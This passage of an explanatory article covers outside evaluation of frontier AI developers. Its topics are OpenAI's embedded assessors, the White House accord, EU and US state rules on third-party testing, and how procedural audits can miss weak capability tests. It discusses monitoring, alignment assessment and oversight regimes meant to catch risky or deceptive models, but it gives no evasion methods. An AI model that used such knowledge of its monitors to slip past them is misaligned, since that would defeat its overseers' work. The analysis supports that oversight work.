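Most of this work belongs to the mitigation assessment, since OpenAI relies on alignment and monitoring to make its internal use of models safe. None of the four assessors is assigned to determine whether a model has crossed a weapons or cyber threshold. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none would do what he considered an embedded evaluator's main job, checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

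Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under those conditions, an employee is unlikely to report a problem that managers would prefer to hide. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, all closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, also said that the structure made it easy for the company to conceal things.

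Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team may explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

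OpenAI replied to its critics that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. But the terms still fall well short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same criticism, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR's task is narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed.

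### An auditor in the White House accord

OpenAI says its four assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page agreement on 29 September. Each company agreed to set up controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The agreement creates no legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

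The outside assessor is to check whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This covers only part of the mitigation assessment. A filter designed to block 60% of dangerous requests operates as intended if it blocks 60%, even if that is too few. The check also doesn't cover whether the company measured the model's abilities correctly.

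The accord doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will have a large say in what their auditors look for. The framework in a June 2026 executive order is also voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes it as a continuation of the testing commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023, with more emphasis on cybersecurity and national security.

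### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

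The chapter follows the two stages closely. A signatory identifies the systemic risks and analyses each one with model evaluations, threat models and estimates of likelihood and severity. It must set acceptance criteria beforehand, including measurable risk tiers, and leave a safety margin for test errors and safeguard failures. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It records its reasoning and results in a Model Report, which the EU's AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on sale.

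Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to running their own tests. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early enough, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

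Both exceptions are reasonable, since a minor update doesn't need a full outside assessment, and a shortage of experts shouldn't stop every release. But the developer itself compares the new model with the earlier one. If it has underestimated the new model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, it will also wrongly conclude that no outside assessment is needed.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike an embedded evaluator, the Commission doesn't need the developer's consent. Its experts can examine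 both abilities and safeguards, but the Commission doesn't have to evaluate any particular model.

### Disclosure in California and New York, audits in Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

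The law therefore doesn't require outside evaluators at either stage, though it mentions them at both. A developer that used none for a model would have to disclose this, which creates some pressure to use them. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published framework or a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it relies on published frameworks and incident reports and does not require outside testing. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028.

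Congress could still override these laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), thezvi discussed a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would have overridden a good deal of state law. He doubted that the bill was better than no federal law.

| Rule | Status | Role of outsiders | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review of Risk Reports | Company policy, which Anthropic can change | Published review in the cases described above; public or private review if the Trust asks | Both stages |
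| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Company policy | Check that the company followed its procedures | Procedure only |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges on embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Long-term work inside the company | Procedure and alignment as promised; narrower at OpenAI so far |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Check that controls work as intended | Part of the mitigation assessment |
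| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Evaluation of the model, with two exceptions | Mainly the capability assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | None required; developers disclose any involvement | Disclosure about both stages |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | None required | Disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Depends on what auditors have to judge |

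### Can an audit of procedure find a bad assessment?

Suppose a framework requires ten attempts at a hacking task, a written report and the chief executive's signature. The testers use a poor prompt, the model fails ten times, and the chief executive signs. An auditor who compares the records with the framework will find no violations, even though the company has learned almost nothing about what the model can do.

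Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 is a real example. The company asked its researchers whether the model could replace a junior colleague and reported the answers. It took METR's review of the questions themselves to reveal that the answer options were too coarse to support the conclusion.

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic told readers that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Checking that Anthropic had published the report on time and marked the redactions wouldn't have revealed this discrepancy.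 METR found it because it could read both versions and understood why the difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered.

Audits of procedure are still useful because they can reveal that a company skipped a test, ignored its own deadline or left a safeguard off. An auditor who compared promised coverage with the system's logs might have caught the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters much sooner. Such audits are also cheaper, and auditors are more likely to agree on whether a test took place than on whether it was good.

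The worst effect of audits may be to encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. A company that promises 300 test attempts can fail an audit by making 299, but one that promises "appropriate" testing can hardly fail. California's penalties for breaking a published framework create the same incentive. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on internal deployment. OpenAI also keeps a separate document for its legal obligations. An auditor who checks only the legal document might never test the promises the company makes elsewhere.

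Auditors would find it hard to judge the whole release decision because no law or industry standard fixes how much risk is acceptable. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, but an AI auditor who thought a release too dangerous would often have only their own judgement to set against the developer's.

A law could avoid most of this difficulty by having auditors assess whether the tests could have detected the danger if it were present, and whether the results support the developer's conclusions. Auditors need expertise and access to confidential information to answer these questions, but they don't have to decide how much risk society should accept. METR's reviews show that such assessments are possible, and the Illinois audits would be much more useful if they included them.

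### Are there enough assessors?

METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI each have six members. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord wanted a team of that size, they would need 36 people who understand how dangerous-capability tests go wrong, have no financial ties to the company they assess, and can keep its secrets. Each company would probably also need other specialists, since people who study deception in models may know little about virology.

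Measures to protect trade secrets would make the shortage worse. In the October talks, the companies discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, and OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods. Conflict-of-interest rules also exclude many of the people who know most about these models, because they have worked for the developers or hold shares in them.

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More staff would have helped, but a longer visit might have helped as much.

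METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should let it hire and train people without taking fees from the companies it assesses. Consultancies such as Accenture can grow faster, but they sell other services to large companies and have more reason to avoid offending them. Assessors also need security that matches the sensitivity of the information they receive. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds unredacted Risk Reports will be a more attractive target.

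The shortage matters in Europe because the rules there allow a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator to release its model without one. The AI Office could limit how often this happens by keeping a public list of qualified evaluators and asking any developer that claims the exception which ones it approached.
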